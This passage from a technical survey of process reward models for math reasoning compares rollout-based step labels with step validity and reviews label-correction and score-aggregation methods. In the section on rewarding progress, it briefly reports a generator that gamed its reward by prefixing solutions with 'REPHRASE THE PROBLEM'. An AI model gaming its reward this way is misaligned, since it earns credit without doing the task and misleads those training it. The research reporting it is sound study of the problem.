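More rollouts make the estimate of the success probability $q_t$ more precise, and binary search reduces the compute needed, but $q_t$ still does not measure validity. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, treat validity and utility as separate criteria and note that neither implies the other. Their survey classifies human correctness labels for PRM training as validity data and rollout success rates as utility data. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some papers use "process reward model" for models that judge steps and others for models that predict eventual success.

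### Looking back and looking forward

Whether a step is valid depends only on the problem and the solution so far, not on what a model will do next. Two annotators may disagree about a difficult step, but their disagreement is about the mathematics.

Success probability measures how likely the whole prefix is to lead to a correct final answer, not whether its last step is valid. This is why the correct subtraction in the pens example had no successes. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that a rollout label reflects what happens after a step rather than the step's own correctness, which makes the actual error hard to locate.

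The two properties also behave differently after an error. Let $v_t$ be 1 if none of the first $t$ steps contains an error, and 0 otherwise. Adding a step cannot remove an earlier error, so

$$v_{t+1} \le v_t.$$

Jia and colleagues count a prefix as correct only if every step in it is correct. The probability of success, however, can rise again after a wrong step. Suppose step 2 contains a wrong product and the probability of success after it, $q_2$, is 0.25. If step 3 recalculates the product correctly, $q_3$ may be 0.9, but the prefix is still flawed because step 2 is wrong.

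Whether an earlier error still matters depends on the kind of reasoning. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) studies models that write long solutions and often correct themselves, so correct steps can follow wrong ones. Its labels distinguish steps that carry an error forward from steps that end it. A language model judge assigns these labels because a success rate alone would not distinguish the two.

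### Four combinations

The table gives four possible first steps, with invented success probabilities, for counting the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The correct answer is 400.

| Case | Step | Success probability (invented) | Chance of a hard label of 1 with 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and promising | 500 are divisible by 2, 200 by 5, and 100 by both | 0.95 | over 99.9% |
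| Valid but unpromising | The list begins 1, 3, 7, 9, 11, 13, so continue it to 1,000 | 0.05 | 34% |
| Invalid but recoverable | 500 are divisible by 2, 200 by 5, and 50 by both | 0.40 | 98% |
| Invalid and fatal | 500 are divisible by 2 and 200 by 5, so 700 are divisible by 2 or 5 | 0 | 0% |

Listing all 400 numbers is a sound method, but a completer will probably skip one or miscount. The mistake in "50 by both" is easy to repair, because a completer that divides 1,000 by 10 gets 100. The step in the last row counts the multiples of 10 twice, and this completer never corrects the error. It subtracts 700 from 1,000 and answers 300.

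Rollouts score the first and last steps well but rank the middle two in the wrong order. The invalid step has eight times the success probability of the valid one, so any cut-off on $q_t$ that accepts the valid step also accepts the invalid one. More rollouts would only confirm this order. Recoveries are not rare. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that most continuations from a deliberately corrupted step still reached the correct answer.

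### The perfect completer

A stronger completer may not solve the problem, even though it would fail less often from valid steps. The following argument is a deduction, not an experimental result.

Suppose a completer could solve every training problem from any starting point. Given a prefix with an error, it would discard the faulty work and solve the problem again. Every rollout would succeed, so $q_t$ and the soft and hard labels would all be 1 for every unfinished prefix, valid or not. A rule that compares a step with the one before it would find no change. Only the last step could get a different label, because it already states an answer. The labels would carry no more information than a check of the final answer, which is what an ORM learns from.

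The argument depends on what "perfect" means. A completer might make no new mistakes but never correct earlier ones. It would finish the list of 400 numbers correctly and follow "50 by both" to a wrong answer. Its success rate would match the correctness of the prefix, except where an error leaves the final answer unchanged, so its labels would be very good. But training a model to reach right answers rewards self-correction as well as accuracy, so the usual ways of making a completer stronger are unlikely to produce one that leaves earlier mistakes uncorrected.

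No real completer is perfect, so the argument describes a trend rather than the labels in any current dataset. A formula in *Rewarding Progress* by Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) shows how the trend can reverse. If a model succeeds with probability $q$, and a checker picks out a right answer whenever one of K attempts contains it, the combination succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-q)^K.$$

If one attempt from a step reaches the correct answer with probability $q$, at least one of $K$ independent attempts does so with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. This is also the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 with $K$ rollouts. Suppose $q$ is 0.5 after a valid step and 0.1 after an invalid one. The gap between the two success probabilities is 0.40 with one attempt, 0.60 with three, 0.43 with eight and 0.03 with 32. Making the completer stronger by allowing more attempts therefore widens the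 gap at first, but eventually the completer succeeds almost as often after the invalid step as after the valid one.

The comparison of seven completers by Xie and colleagues fits this trend only weakly, because the smaller models that beat the largest one were specialised for mathematics. A better completer can reduce the number of valid steps that rollouts label as invalid, but a high success rate still does not mean that a step is valid.

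### What a process reward should measure

Zhang and colleagues want a PRM to judge the current step, and they argue that training it on rollouts limits how well it performs and generalises.

Li and colleagues, who developed BetaPRM, deliberately define the quality of a step as the success probability of its prefix instead of giving the step a separate correctness label. A PRM that guides a solution in progress has only the prefix as input, and even when the prefix contains no obvious error, its outcome is uncertain. A follow-up from October 2026, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, also models the success probability of the prefix.

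Both definitions are coherent, and success probability suits a PRM that guides a search. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) lists debugging, education and tool-using agents as cases where validity matters, because a single wrong step can do damage even if the final answer is right. A student who copies "50 by both" has learned something false, however often rollouts from that step reach the right answer.

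Some methods try to separate error detection from value estimation within one model. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) describes the two as distinct but complementary. Its PRM first checks a step for mathematical and consistency errors, then uses the result to calculate a reward.

Jia and colleagues instead try to learn validity from final answers without any rollouts. Their PRM predicts the probability $p_t$ that each prefix contains an error, and the method combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

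$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

With a small $\alpha$, the prefixes most likely to contain an error dominate the sum, in line with the principle that one wrong step makes a solution wrong. Taking only the largest $p_t$ failed because the model learned to make meaningful predictions only at the last step, like an ORM. The team proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising the loss recovers the true prefix labels. One assumption is that the training label shows whether the reasoning contains an error. In practice, the label shows only whether the final answer is right, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning breaks this assumption.

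### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues want process rewards that improve a generator. They reject validity as the target because a generator may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it discovers an answer. They also reject plain success probability, because it mixes the effect of a step with the chance of success the prefix already had. In their example, beam search keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raises it by 0.20, because the harmful step started from a prefix that was more likely to succeed.

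They therefore reward progress, the change in success probability across the step. If $\mu$ is the completer, which they call the prover, the progress made by step $t$ is

$$A_t^{\mu} = q_t^{\mu} - q_{t-1}^{\mu}.$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the advantage. The full reward adds it to the success probability under the generator $\pi$ that is being improved:

$$q_t^{\pi} + \alpha A_t^{\mu},$$

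where $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. The team trains models called process advantage verifiers (PAVs) to predict the advantage from rollout data.

Progress is a closer measure of the individual step, but it still doesn't measure validity. In the pens example, the wrong discount in step 2 has an advantage of −0.625, but the correct subtraction in step 3 also has a negative advantage, −0.25, because it makes recovery less likely. A later step that repaired the discount would have a large positive advantage even though the prefix would still contain the error. Progress is therefore useful for teaching a generator to correct itself, but not for locating the first error.

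The choice of prover matters. If the prover is the generator itself, adding its advantage leaves the expected training update the same as with outcome rewards alone, because standard policy-gradient training already accounts for it. A very weak prover fails from almost every prefix and a very strong one succeeds from almost all of them, so both give advantages near zero. Setlur and colleagues prove, for an idealised form of training, that a useful prover must distinguish between the steps the generator might take without ranking them too differently from the generator.

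Their experiments support using a prover of intermediate strength. They fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH and built stronger provers by letting a model make K attempts. For the 2-billion-parameter generator, four attempts worked better than two or 32. For the largest generator, the 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 27-billion-parameter one. These results support part of the perfect-completer argument, but the experiments measured how much a generator improved, not how accurately the labels identified invalid steps.

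With four attempts as the prover, beam search guided by PAVs was over 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an ORM, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Searching step by step could explain some of that gain, but beam search guided by PAVs also beat beam search guided by success probability alone. In reinforcement learning, PAVs raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards and matched the accuracy of outcome rewards with about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the best choice even for training the 9-billion-parameter generator. It isn't clear how to keep choosing good provers as a generator changes, and the team did not update theirs during training.

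Subtracting the earlier success probability avoids rewarding steps that contribute nothing. When $q_t^{\mu}$ itself was added to the reward, the generator learned to begin its solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover can succeed after that line, so the line earned a reward. Its advantage is about zero, because the prover could have succeeded just as well without it.

### When success probability is the right target

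Rollouts also have a use in reinforcement learning that does not involve judging whether a step is valid. PPO, the algorithm used with *Math-Shepherd*, normally trains a value network to predict the eventual reward from each point in a solution. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces that network with rollouts. The model being trained writes nine continuations from each step, and the fraction that succeed is the estimated value. The change in value across a step determines the step's credit.

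Here, if the model usually fails after a valid step, that step has low value for that model, and training should take this into account. The completer's failures are therefore not labelling errors. The labels also stay current, since each new version of the model produces its own rollouts.

The team compared both kinds of estimate with a close approximation of the true value, computed from 256 rollouts per step. When they sampled five possible next steps, PPO's value network picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training, while the rollouts consistently did much better. Each VinePPO update took up to twice as long as a PPO update for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Even so, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in two-thirds of the total time for the larger model and a third of the time for the smaller one.

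The rollouts in VinePPO make individual updates less noisy than updates based on outcome rewards alone, and less biased than updates based on a poor value network. They don't change the average update, which is consistent with Setlur and colleagues' finding that a generator's own advantages add nothing to it.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly change the model's chance of success. A valid line of routine algebra and an invalid line that the model easily repairs may both have an advantage of zero, so an advantage of zero doesn't show whether a step is valid.

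### Training on both signals

BiRM, the model with two outputs in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, borrows its design from A\*, a path-finding algorithm that adds the cost of the route so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. BiRM scores a prefix as

$$f(s_t) = g(s_t) + \beta\,h(s_t),$$

where $g$ combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, $h$ is the predicted chance of success, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged each step to supply the correctness labels. Training minimises the squared error of both outputs together.

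On PRMBench, a test of error detection, a PRM trained on correctness did better on early steps and a value model did better on later ones. This fits the view in MiPS that success after an early step is weak evidence about that step. Near the end of a solution, little can still go wrong, so success depends mainly on the work already done. BiRM did better than both models at every stage.

BiRM also selected better solutions. Averaged over three test sets and candidate pools of 128, 256 and 512 solutions, it beat the correctness-only PRM by 1.1, 2.0 and 2.6 points for the three base models, and a *Math-Shepherd* PRM by 2.0, 2.0 and 2.8 points. In beam search on MATH500, it beat the correctness-only PRM by up to 3.8 points. BiRM learned from two sets of labels, so some of the gain may come from the extra supervision rather than from the way it combines the scores.

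Adding the two scores works better for selection and search than for finding errors. With $\beta = 1$, a prefix with a correctness score of 0.2 and a success probability of 0.9 gets 1.1, the same as a prefix with the two values swapped. A user who wants to know whether the reasoning is sound has to look at the correctness score $g$ alone. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines the two before training, by adding a discounted reward for a successful rollout to each step's correctness reward, so its PRM learns only the sum.

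### How to combine the step scores

The right way to combine step scores into one score for the whole solution also depends on what the step scores mean. The product and the minimum both work for scores that measure whether each step is valid.

Neither the product nor the minimum suits success probabilities. Each probability already takes into account everything written so far, so multiplying them counts the same evidence repeatedly. The minimum often comes from an early step, which is the problem described in the MiPS paper. Suppose a correct solution takes a difficult route and gets scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, while a wrong solution gets 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The wrong solution has the higher product (0.15 to 0.13) and the higher minimum (0.5 to 0.3), but the correct one has the higher last score (0.95 to 0.5).

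Zhang and colleagues tested all three rules in Best-of-8 selection. The table gives average accuracy over their seven benchmarks.

| Training labels | Samples | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, hard | 860,000 | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Rollouts, hard | 3 million | 64.0 | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| Rollouts, soft | 3 million | 63.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
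| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.7 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

The last score worked best for PRMs trained on each of the four sets of rollout labels, and the minimum worked best for the two sets made by judging the steps directly. The choice of score can change an experiment's conclusion. With the product of the scores, none of these PRMs beat the majority vote of 66.2%, but with the last score, the two trained on the team's hard rollout labels did. On the 860,000 solutions labelled both ways, the PRM trained on rollout labels did 1.4 points better than the one trained on the judge's labels when using the last score, but 1.5 points worse when using the minimum.

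Earlier results mostly agree. Lightman and colleagues found only minor differences between the product and the minimum for their human-labelled PRM. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), the last score beat both for a PRM trained on soft rollout labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) likewise found that the last score did poorly with PRM800K and much better with *Math-Shepherd* data. But it also found that the minimum generally worked well for Best-of-N and the product for weighted voting, so the last score isn't always the best choice for rollout-trained PRMs.

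Selecting solutions by the last score uses a PRM as an ORM, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is not its intended purpose. Training on the earlier steps may still help. The PRM in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* selected better solutions than an ORM even when only its last score was used. The paper suggests that learning to score every step gives the model a better internal representation of the solution, which improves its last score.

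## Wrong steps labelled correct because the completer recovered

Under the usual hard label, an invalid step becomes a false positive if even one rollout from it reaches the correct final answer. Rollouts can do this in several ways, and a fix to the labelling method that detects one may miss the others.

### Five ways back to the right answer

Suppose a school buys 15 boxes of 12 pencils, and two pencils in every box are broken, leaving 180 − 30 = 150 usable pencils. A solution begins with the wrong step "15 × 12 = 170". The table shows five invented continuations that still end at 150.

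| Route | What the rollout writes next | What a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Open correction | Wait, 15 × 12 is 180, not 170. 180 − 30 = 150 | A statement that the step was wrong |
| Silent recomputation | 15 × 12 − 15 × 2 = 180 − 30 = 150 | Two values for the same product |
| Cancelling error | 170 − 30 = 150 | A second false equation |
| Guess or recall | So 150 pencils are usable | An answer without a derivation |
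| Step not needed | Each box has 10 usable pencils, and 15 × 10 = 150 | Nothing wrong after the first step |

Guessing correctly is easiest when few answers are possible. If the question were whether 145 pupils could each have a pencil, a coin toss would be right half the time.

Many flaws in real solutions are never corrected. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators study solutions in which a 4-billion-parameter model reached the right answer through unsound reasoning. They sorted 131 cases into six types. In the largest group, of 34 cases, the model applied an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. In 22 cases a bad method happened to give the right number, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 15 cases the error could not affect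 the answer. For example, a solution might find $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks only for $|x|$.

Another 21 cases were what the team calls miracle steps, where the right expression appears after a confused derivation that does not lead to it. To test whether the model could produce these answers without reasoning, the team had it write only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Answers to AIME, one of the competitions in the test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues conclude that the model probably remembers some answers from its training data. A completer that remembers the answer can reach it from almost any prefix, including one that contains an error.

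### Stronger completers recover more often

With a stronger completer, open correction and silent recomputation should both become more common, because the completer is more likely to notice a wrong step and to get the calculation right when redoing it. Recall may also become more common if the stronger model has seen more problems with their answers. When the invalid step was never needed, a stronger completer is more likely to finish the rest correctly. Cancelling errors should become rarer because they require a second mistake, and so should lucky guesses, because a completer that can solve the problem has less need to guess.

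The best direct evidence comes from experiments that insert a known error and let a model continue. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first few steps of solutions to 100 grade-school problems, with the result of one equation in each changed to a wrong number. They compared each model's accuracy after these altered steps with its accuracy after the correct ones.

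| Model | Accuracy after correct steps | Accuracy after a wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 89% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Average of all 13 | 96.4% | 78.4% |

The wrong step made almost no difference to the strongest models' success rates, so rollouts from these models would label nearly all of these errors correct. Even the weakest model would produce many false positives. If it succeeds 22% of the time on average, between 22% and 86% of wrong steps would have at least one success in eight rollouts. The share would be 86% if every problem had the same success rate, and 22% if the model always recovered on some problems and never on the rest.

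The models also responded to errors in different ways. GPT-4o-mini left "42 + 14 = 54" uncorrected and used the wrong total to reach its answer. Gemini 3 Flash identified a wrong amount as a typo and recalculated it. Given the same error, Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes and redid the calculation, but never identified the wrong line.

These inserted errors are probably easier to repair than natural ones. A completer given "9 × 4 = 15" can usually do the multiplication correctly. A model's own mistakes are more likely to involve steps that are difficult for it, and it may repeat them if it retries.

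### Models that revise their own reasoning

Reasoning models write a long draft before their answer, and often stop to check or abandon part of it. Reinforcement learning on final answers rewards this behaviour, and some methods train it directly. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) teaches a model to prefer a continuation that explicitly corrects a wrong step over one that builds on it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) starts some training attempts from reasoning that already contains an error, so the model is rewarded only if it recovers.

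Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, used a model's own failures instead. They took problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts and sampled one wrong solution to each. They cut that solution where the model's chance of recovering was closest to one half and trained the model to continue from there. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. The trained model lost less accuracy after misleading prefixes, but it also gained less from correct ones. Depending less on the prefix helps a model solve problems but makes it a worse completer, because its success is weaker evidence that the prefix was correct.

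Reasoning models do not always correct an error openly when they recover from it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, placed an arithmetic error at the start of the draft and compared the draft's conclusion with the final answer. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters recovered silently in 55% to 78% of attempts, meaning that the draft's conclusion was wrong but the final answer was right. They corrected the error openly in under 6% of attempts, so at least nine in ten of their recoveries were silent. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 recovered openly in 42.7% of attempts and silently in 20.1%. On harder problems from MATH500, its rates were 81.9% and 10.8%.

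To check whether the R1 models had memorised the answers, the team repeated the test on new, unpublished problems. Silent recovery persisted, as it did when the team hid the question and left the model only the flawed draft to work from. But it was much rarer when the models made their own mistakes. When the 8-billion-parameter model's draft reached a wrong conclusion on a grade-school problem with no error inserted, the final answer was right only about 11% of the time, and the rate was lower still for the other models. This comparison leaves out mistakes the models corrected within the draft, so it does not show that natural errors are rarely repaired.

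*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tested whole reasoning steps instead of single calculations. Starting from a wrong first step typically reduced the accuracy of open reasoning models by only 3.7% to 11.4% compared with starting from the question alone, and the models used extra tokens to recover. A longer rollout can therefore be a sign of recovery, though difficult problems also produce longer rollouts.

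Recovery depends on how much of the faulty solution the completer has to keep. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at 2026 AIME problems, cut each at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. In the examples shown, success rates were high after early cuts, then fell sharply and stayed low. Some of the early successes may not be recoveries, because an early prefix might not yet contain an error. Prefixes cut after the drop may include several steps that depend on the mistake, so the completer has more to undo. When rollouts recover from an error but not from the steps built on it, hard labels mark a later step as the first error, as in the pens example. *SCAN* (2025) found that rollouts tend to locate errors too late.

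### How often right answers hide flawed reasoning

Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, kept those with right answers and checked their reasoning by hand. They found process errors in 5.1% of these solutions on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. The *ProcessBench* annotators had also found such errors more often on harder problems. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human checkers judged the reasoning sound in 49.6% of 117 solutions with right answers to olympiad-type problems.

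The rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) used an automatic reasoning score and counted everything below 0.8 as flawed. By that measure, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters used flawed reasoning in 44% to 63% of their correct answers to GSM8K problems, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 5.1%. The models differ, but the gap is so large that the threshold probably explains much of it. The hand-checked figures are more useful for judging how often a solution contains an actual mistake.

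Newer models still reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which their 4-billion-parameter model had reached right answers only through unsound reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4's in 11 of 26 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. Because the team selected problems that invite this failure, the rates on ordinary problems should be lower.

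All these studies evaluate whole solutions, so they are only indirect evidence about step labels. They measure how often a solution with a correct answer contains an error, but false positives depend on how often an error is followed by a correct answer. These rates can differ greatly. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems, and 11.9% of the solutions with correct answers contain an error. Flawed solutions with correct answers are then 9.5% of all solutions, and those with wrong answers are 20%. About a third of all flawed solutions therefore reach the correct answer, nearly three times the 11.9% found by hand. With eight rollouts from each error, the share of errors with at least one success would probably be higher than a third.

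### Discounting rollouts that correct the step

Xie and colleagues try to remove these successes before computing the label. Their reflection-aware correction gives a language model the problem, the earlier steps, the step under test and a rollout that reached the right answer. If the rollout explicitly revises or rejects the step, the method counts that rollout as a failure.

How well the judge prevents false positives depends on how the rollouts recover. Suppose 40% of rollouts from an invalid step succeed, all by openly correcting the error, and the judge catches 90% of these. With eight rollouts, the chance of labelling the step correct falls from 98% to 28%. If a quarter of the successes instead come from silent recomputation that the judge misses, the chance is 67%.

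By the method's formal definition, silent recomputation, cancelling errors, guesses and steps that the rollout never needed should all pass the check. But the actual prompt also includes an instruction to accept a step only if it is logically sound and mathematically valid given what came before. A judge that followed this instruction could reject "15 × 12 = 170" no matter how the rollout continued. The team did not measure performance on silent recomputation or cancelling errors, or compare the method with a judge that sees the step without the rollout. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from detecting corrections and how much from asking a second model whether the step is right.

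Showing the judge a successful rollout could make it more lenient. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges tend to confirm a final answer instead of checking the steps. Its own test corrupts the reasoning but keeps the right answer, so a judge can reject the solution only by examining the reasoning. The same kind of test would help show which errors the judge in reflection-aware correction can detect.

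Xie and colleagues collected 128,000 solutions for their training data, with about a million steps in total. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct ran eight rollouts per step, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct acted as judge. The correction improved agreement with human labels from PRM800K for all seven completers tested. For the completer used in the training data, agreement rose from 66.5% to 69.3%, so about three labels in ten were still wrong.

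Judging by the reported accuracy and F1 scores, the correction also seems to reject a fair number of valid steps, although the team describes it as a high-precision filter. The method can only change a label from 1 to 0, and the scores fit that only if F1 measures how well the labels identify wrong steps. If it does, wrong steps labelled 0 rise from 34% to 41% of all steps, while valid steps labelled 1 fall from 32% to 28%. Nearly four in ten of the labels the judge changed would then have been right before the change.

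A second stage, noise-aware iterative training, uses the PRM to revise its own training labels. After training on the corrected labels, the PRM scores every step again, and its score $r_t$ replaces any current label that differs from it by more than a threshold $\delta$. The team then retrains the PRM and repeats the process, lowering $\delta$ from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. This can raise labels as well as lower them, so it can also restore valid steps that earlier stages marked wrong. It relies on wrong labels being scattered enough for the PRM to learn the right pattern from the rest. If completers silently repair the same kind of mistake every time, the PRM will learn to score that mistake as correct, and its scores won't correct the labels.

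The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter PRM after each stage. The last column gives average accuracy over four benchmarks when the PRM chose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Training labels | *ProcessBench*, average F1 | First errors found, GSM8K | First errors found, Omni-MATH | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 30.4 | 33.2% | 12.9% | 71.5% |
| With reflection-aware correction | 44.3 | 55.6% | 20.8% | 74.7% |
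| With iterative training as well | 57.4 | 65.5% | 32.9% | 75.9% |

Each stage contributes about half of the 27-point gain in F1. Recalculating the middle score from the two accuracies that the team reports for each problem source gives 47.0 instead of 44.3, which would attribute slightly more of the gain to the correction. The improvement is large for a method that keeps the same solutions and rollouts, but the final PRM still misses two thirds of the first errors on Omni-MATH, where solutions with right answers most often contain flawed reasoning. It selects solutions only about as well as a majority vote, which scored 75.8%. With three other generators, it ranged from 0.9 points below the vote to 1.4 points above.

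For example, one solution that factors 10,101 treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The PRM trained on ordinary hard labels scored this step 0.89. The PRM trained on corrected labels scored it 0.43, and iterative training lowered the score to 0.36.

### Selecting solutions by their success counts

Li and colleagues do not use a judge. They leave the labels in VisualPRM400K as they are and select which solutions to train on.

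Their argument treats a step's success probability $q$ as unknown and gives it a Beta prior with parameters $a$ and $b$, which describes how plausible each value is before any rollouts. After $k$ successes in N rollouts, the updated distribution is a Beta with parameters $a+k$ and $b+N-k$. They call a step reliable if $q$ is at least some threshold $\tau$. The chance that a step with $k$ successes is unreliable is

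$$\eta(k) = \Pr(q < \tau \mid K = k) = I_\tau(a+k,\; b+N-k),$$

where $I_\tau$ is the probability that a variable with this Beta distribution falls below $\tau$. The team proves that $\eta(k)$ decreases with every additional success, whatever the prior. For example, take 16 rollouts, a prior that treats all values of $q$ as equally likely and a threshold of 0.2. A step with one success is unreliable with probability 88%. With four successes the probability is 24%, and with eight it is below 1%. The hard label is 1 in all three cases.

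"Reliable" here means likely to lead to a correct answer, whether or not the step is valid. The method would rate a valid step unreliable if only one of its 16 rollouts succeeded, and an invalid step reliable if 14 did.

For selection, the team combines reliability with a preference for solutions that contain both labels. If $p$ is the share of a solution's steps labelled 1 and $R$ is the average success rate of those steps, the solution's Balanced-Information Score is

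$$\text{BIS} = \big(p(1-p) + \alpha\big)\,R.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is largest when the two labels are equally common. The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.05, keeps solutions with only one kind of label from scoring zero. $R$ is 1 if no step has a positive label.

In one of the paper's examples, a ten-step solution correctly sets up the equation $-6 = 2a - 10$ but then writes $6 = 2a$. The first four steps have an average success rate of about 0.89, and no rollouts from the other six succeed. The solution's score is (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.05) × 0.89 = 0.26. If only two of 16 rollouts from each of the first four steps had succeeded, the score would be 0.04. A solution with ten positive steps and an average success rate of 0.95 would score 0.05. The method ranks the solutions from each source dataset by this score and keeps the top fraction.

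Li and colleagues trained PRMs from two base models and tested them on human step labels. For InternVL2.5-8B, training on the top 10% of solutions gave an F1 of 65.5, compared with 65.1 for the full dataset and 62.9 for a random 10%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed the top 25% to match the full dataset, with both at about 65.5. When the InternVL PRM chose among 16 solutions, training on the top 25% raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points over training on the full dataset, depending on the benchmark.

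Most of this gain comes from preferring solutions that contain both correct and incorrect labels. With the InternVL model and a quarter of the data, that preference alone gave an F1 of 64.7, compared with 65.5 for the full score and 63.4 for a random quarter. Selecting by $R$ alone gave 62.8, slightly worse than random. High success rates are therefore not enough to identify useful training data, partly because solutions in which nearly every rollout succeeds contain few examples of errors.

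Relabelling steps with few successes as wrong did not help either, as Zhang and colleagues also found. On the full dataset, the InternVL model's F1 fell from 65.1 to 64.3 when a positive label required at least two successes in 16 rollouts, and to 63.0 when it required three. Leaving out doubtful solutions avoids marking valid steps in hard problems as wrong, but invalid steps remain in the data if the completer recovers from them often enough.

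## Correct steps labelled wrong because the completer failed

On a difficult problem, every rollout from a correct step can fail, which gives the step a hard label of 0. With eight rollouts, this happens 43% of the time if the completer succeeds one time in ten, and 17% of the time if it succeeds one time in five.

False negatives are most likely near the start of a solution, because the completer still has most of the problem to solve. They also do the most damage there, because many pipelines discard every step after the first 0. Suppose a ten-step solution makes its first mistake in step 8, and the success probabilities after the seven valid steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With eight rollouts per step, all seven get a 1 only 22% of the time. In 43% of cases, the first step gets a 0, so the pipeline keeps only that step, with the wrong label, and discards six valid steps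 and the real mistake. If the first false negative came at step 6 instead, the training data would keep five correct labels before it.

A judge that looks for corrections can't easily catch these cases. When a rollout fails after a valid step, the mistake is in the rollout, and Xie and colleagues point out that this mistake gives no evidence against the step. They therefore leave false negatives to their iterative training stage.

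One of their examples shows how hard it is to trace a low score to a false negative. A solution correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23, but the PRM trained on ordinary hard labels scored this step 0.40. The PRM trained on labels corrected by the judge scored it 0.91. The judge could only change labels from 1 (correct) to 0 (incorrect), so the improvement can't have come from removing false negatives.

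### Failures in the pipeline

A valid step can also get a 0 when the completer solves the problem but the matcher rejects its answer. More rollouts may not help, because these rejections tend to cluster. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured the correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier in 24,998 groups, each containing eight solutions to one problem. At that correlation, eight solutions give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

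As a rough calculation, suppose all eight rollouts reach the right answer and the matcher rejects 14% of right answers overall. If rejections were independent, it would almost never reject all eight. If the rejection rate instead varies between problems according to a Beta distribution, with a correlation of 0.53 between rejections on the same problem, it rejects all eight about 3% of the time. Even with 32 correct rollouts, it would reject them all about 1% of the time.

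*TinyV* (2025) found that correct answers were most often rejected because of differences in language, particularly when the answer or the reference contained words. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses in that audit were correct. A matcher may also reject a correct answer because its units differ from the reference, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours".

Huang and colleagues reduced these errors by asking a language model to check only the answers that a rule-based matcher had rejected. The combination recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were right. But if the second check accepts 2% of wrong answers, a step whose eight rollouts all fail still has a 15% chance of receiving a hard label of 1, because one false success is enough.

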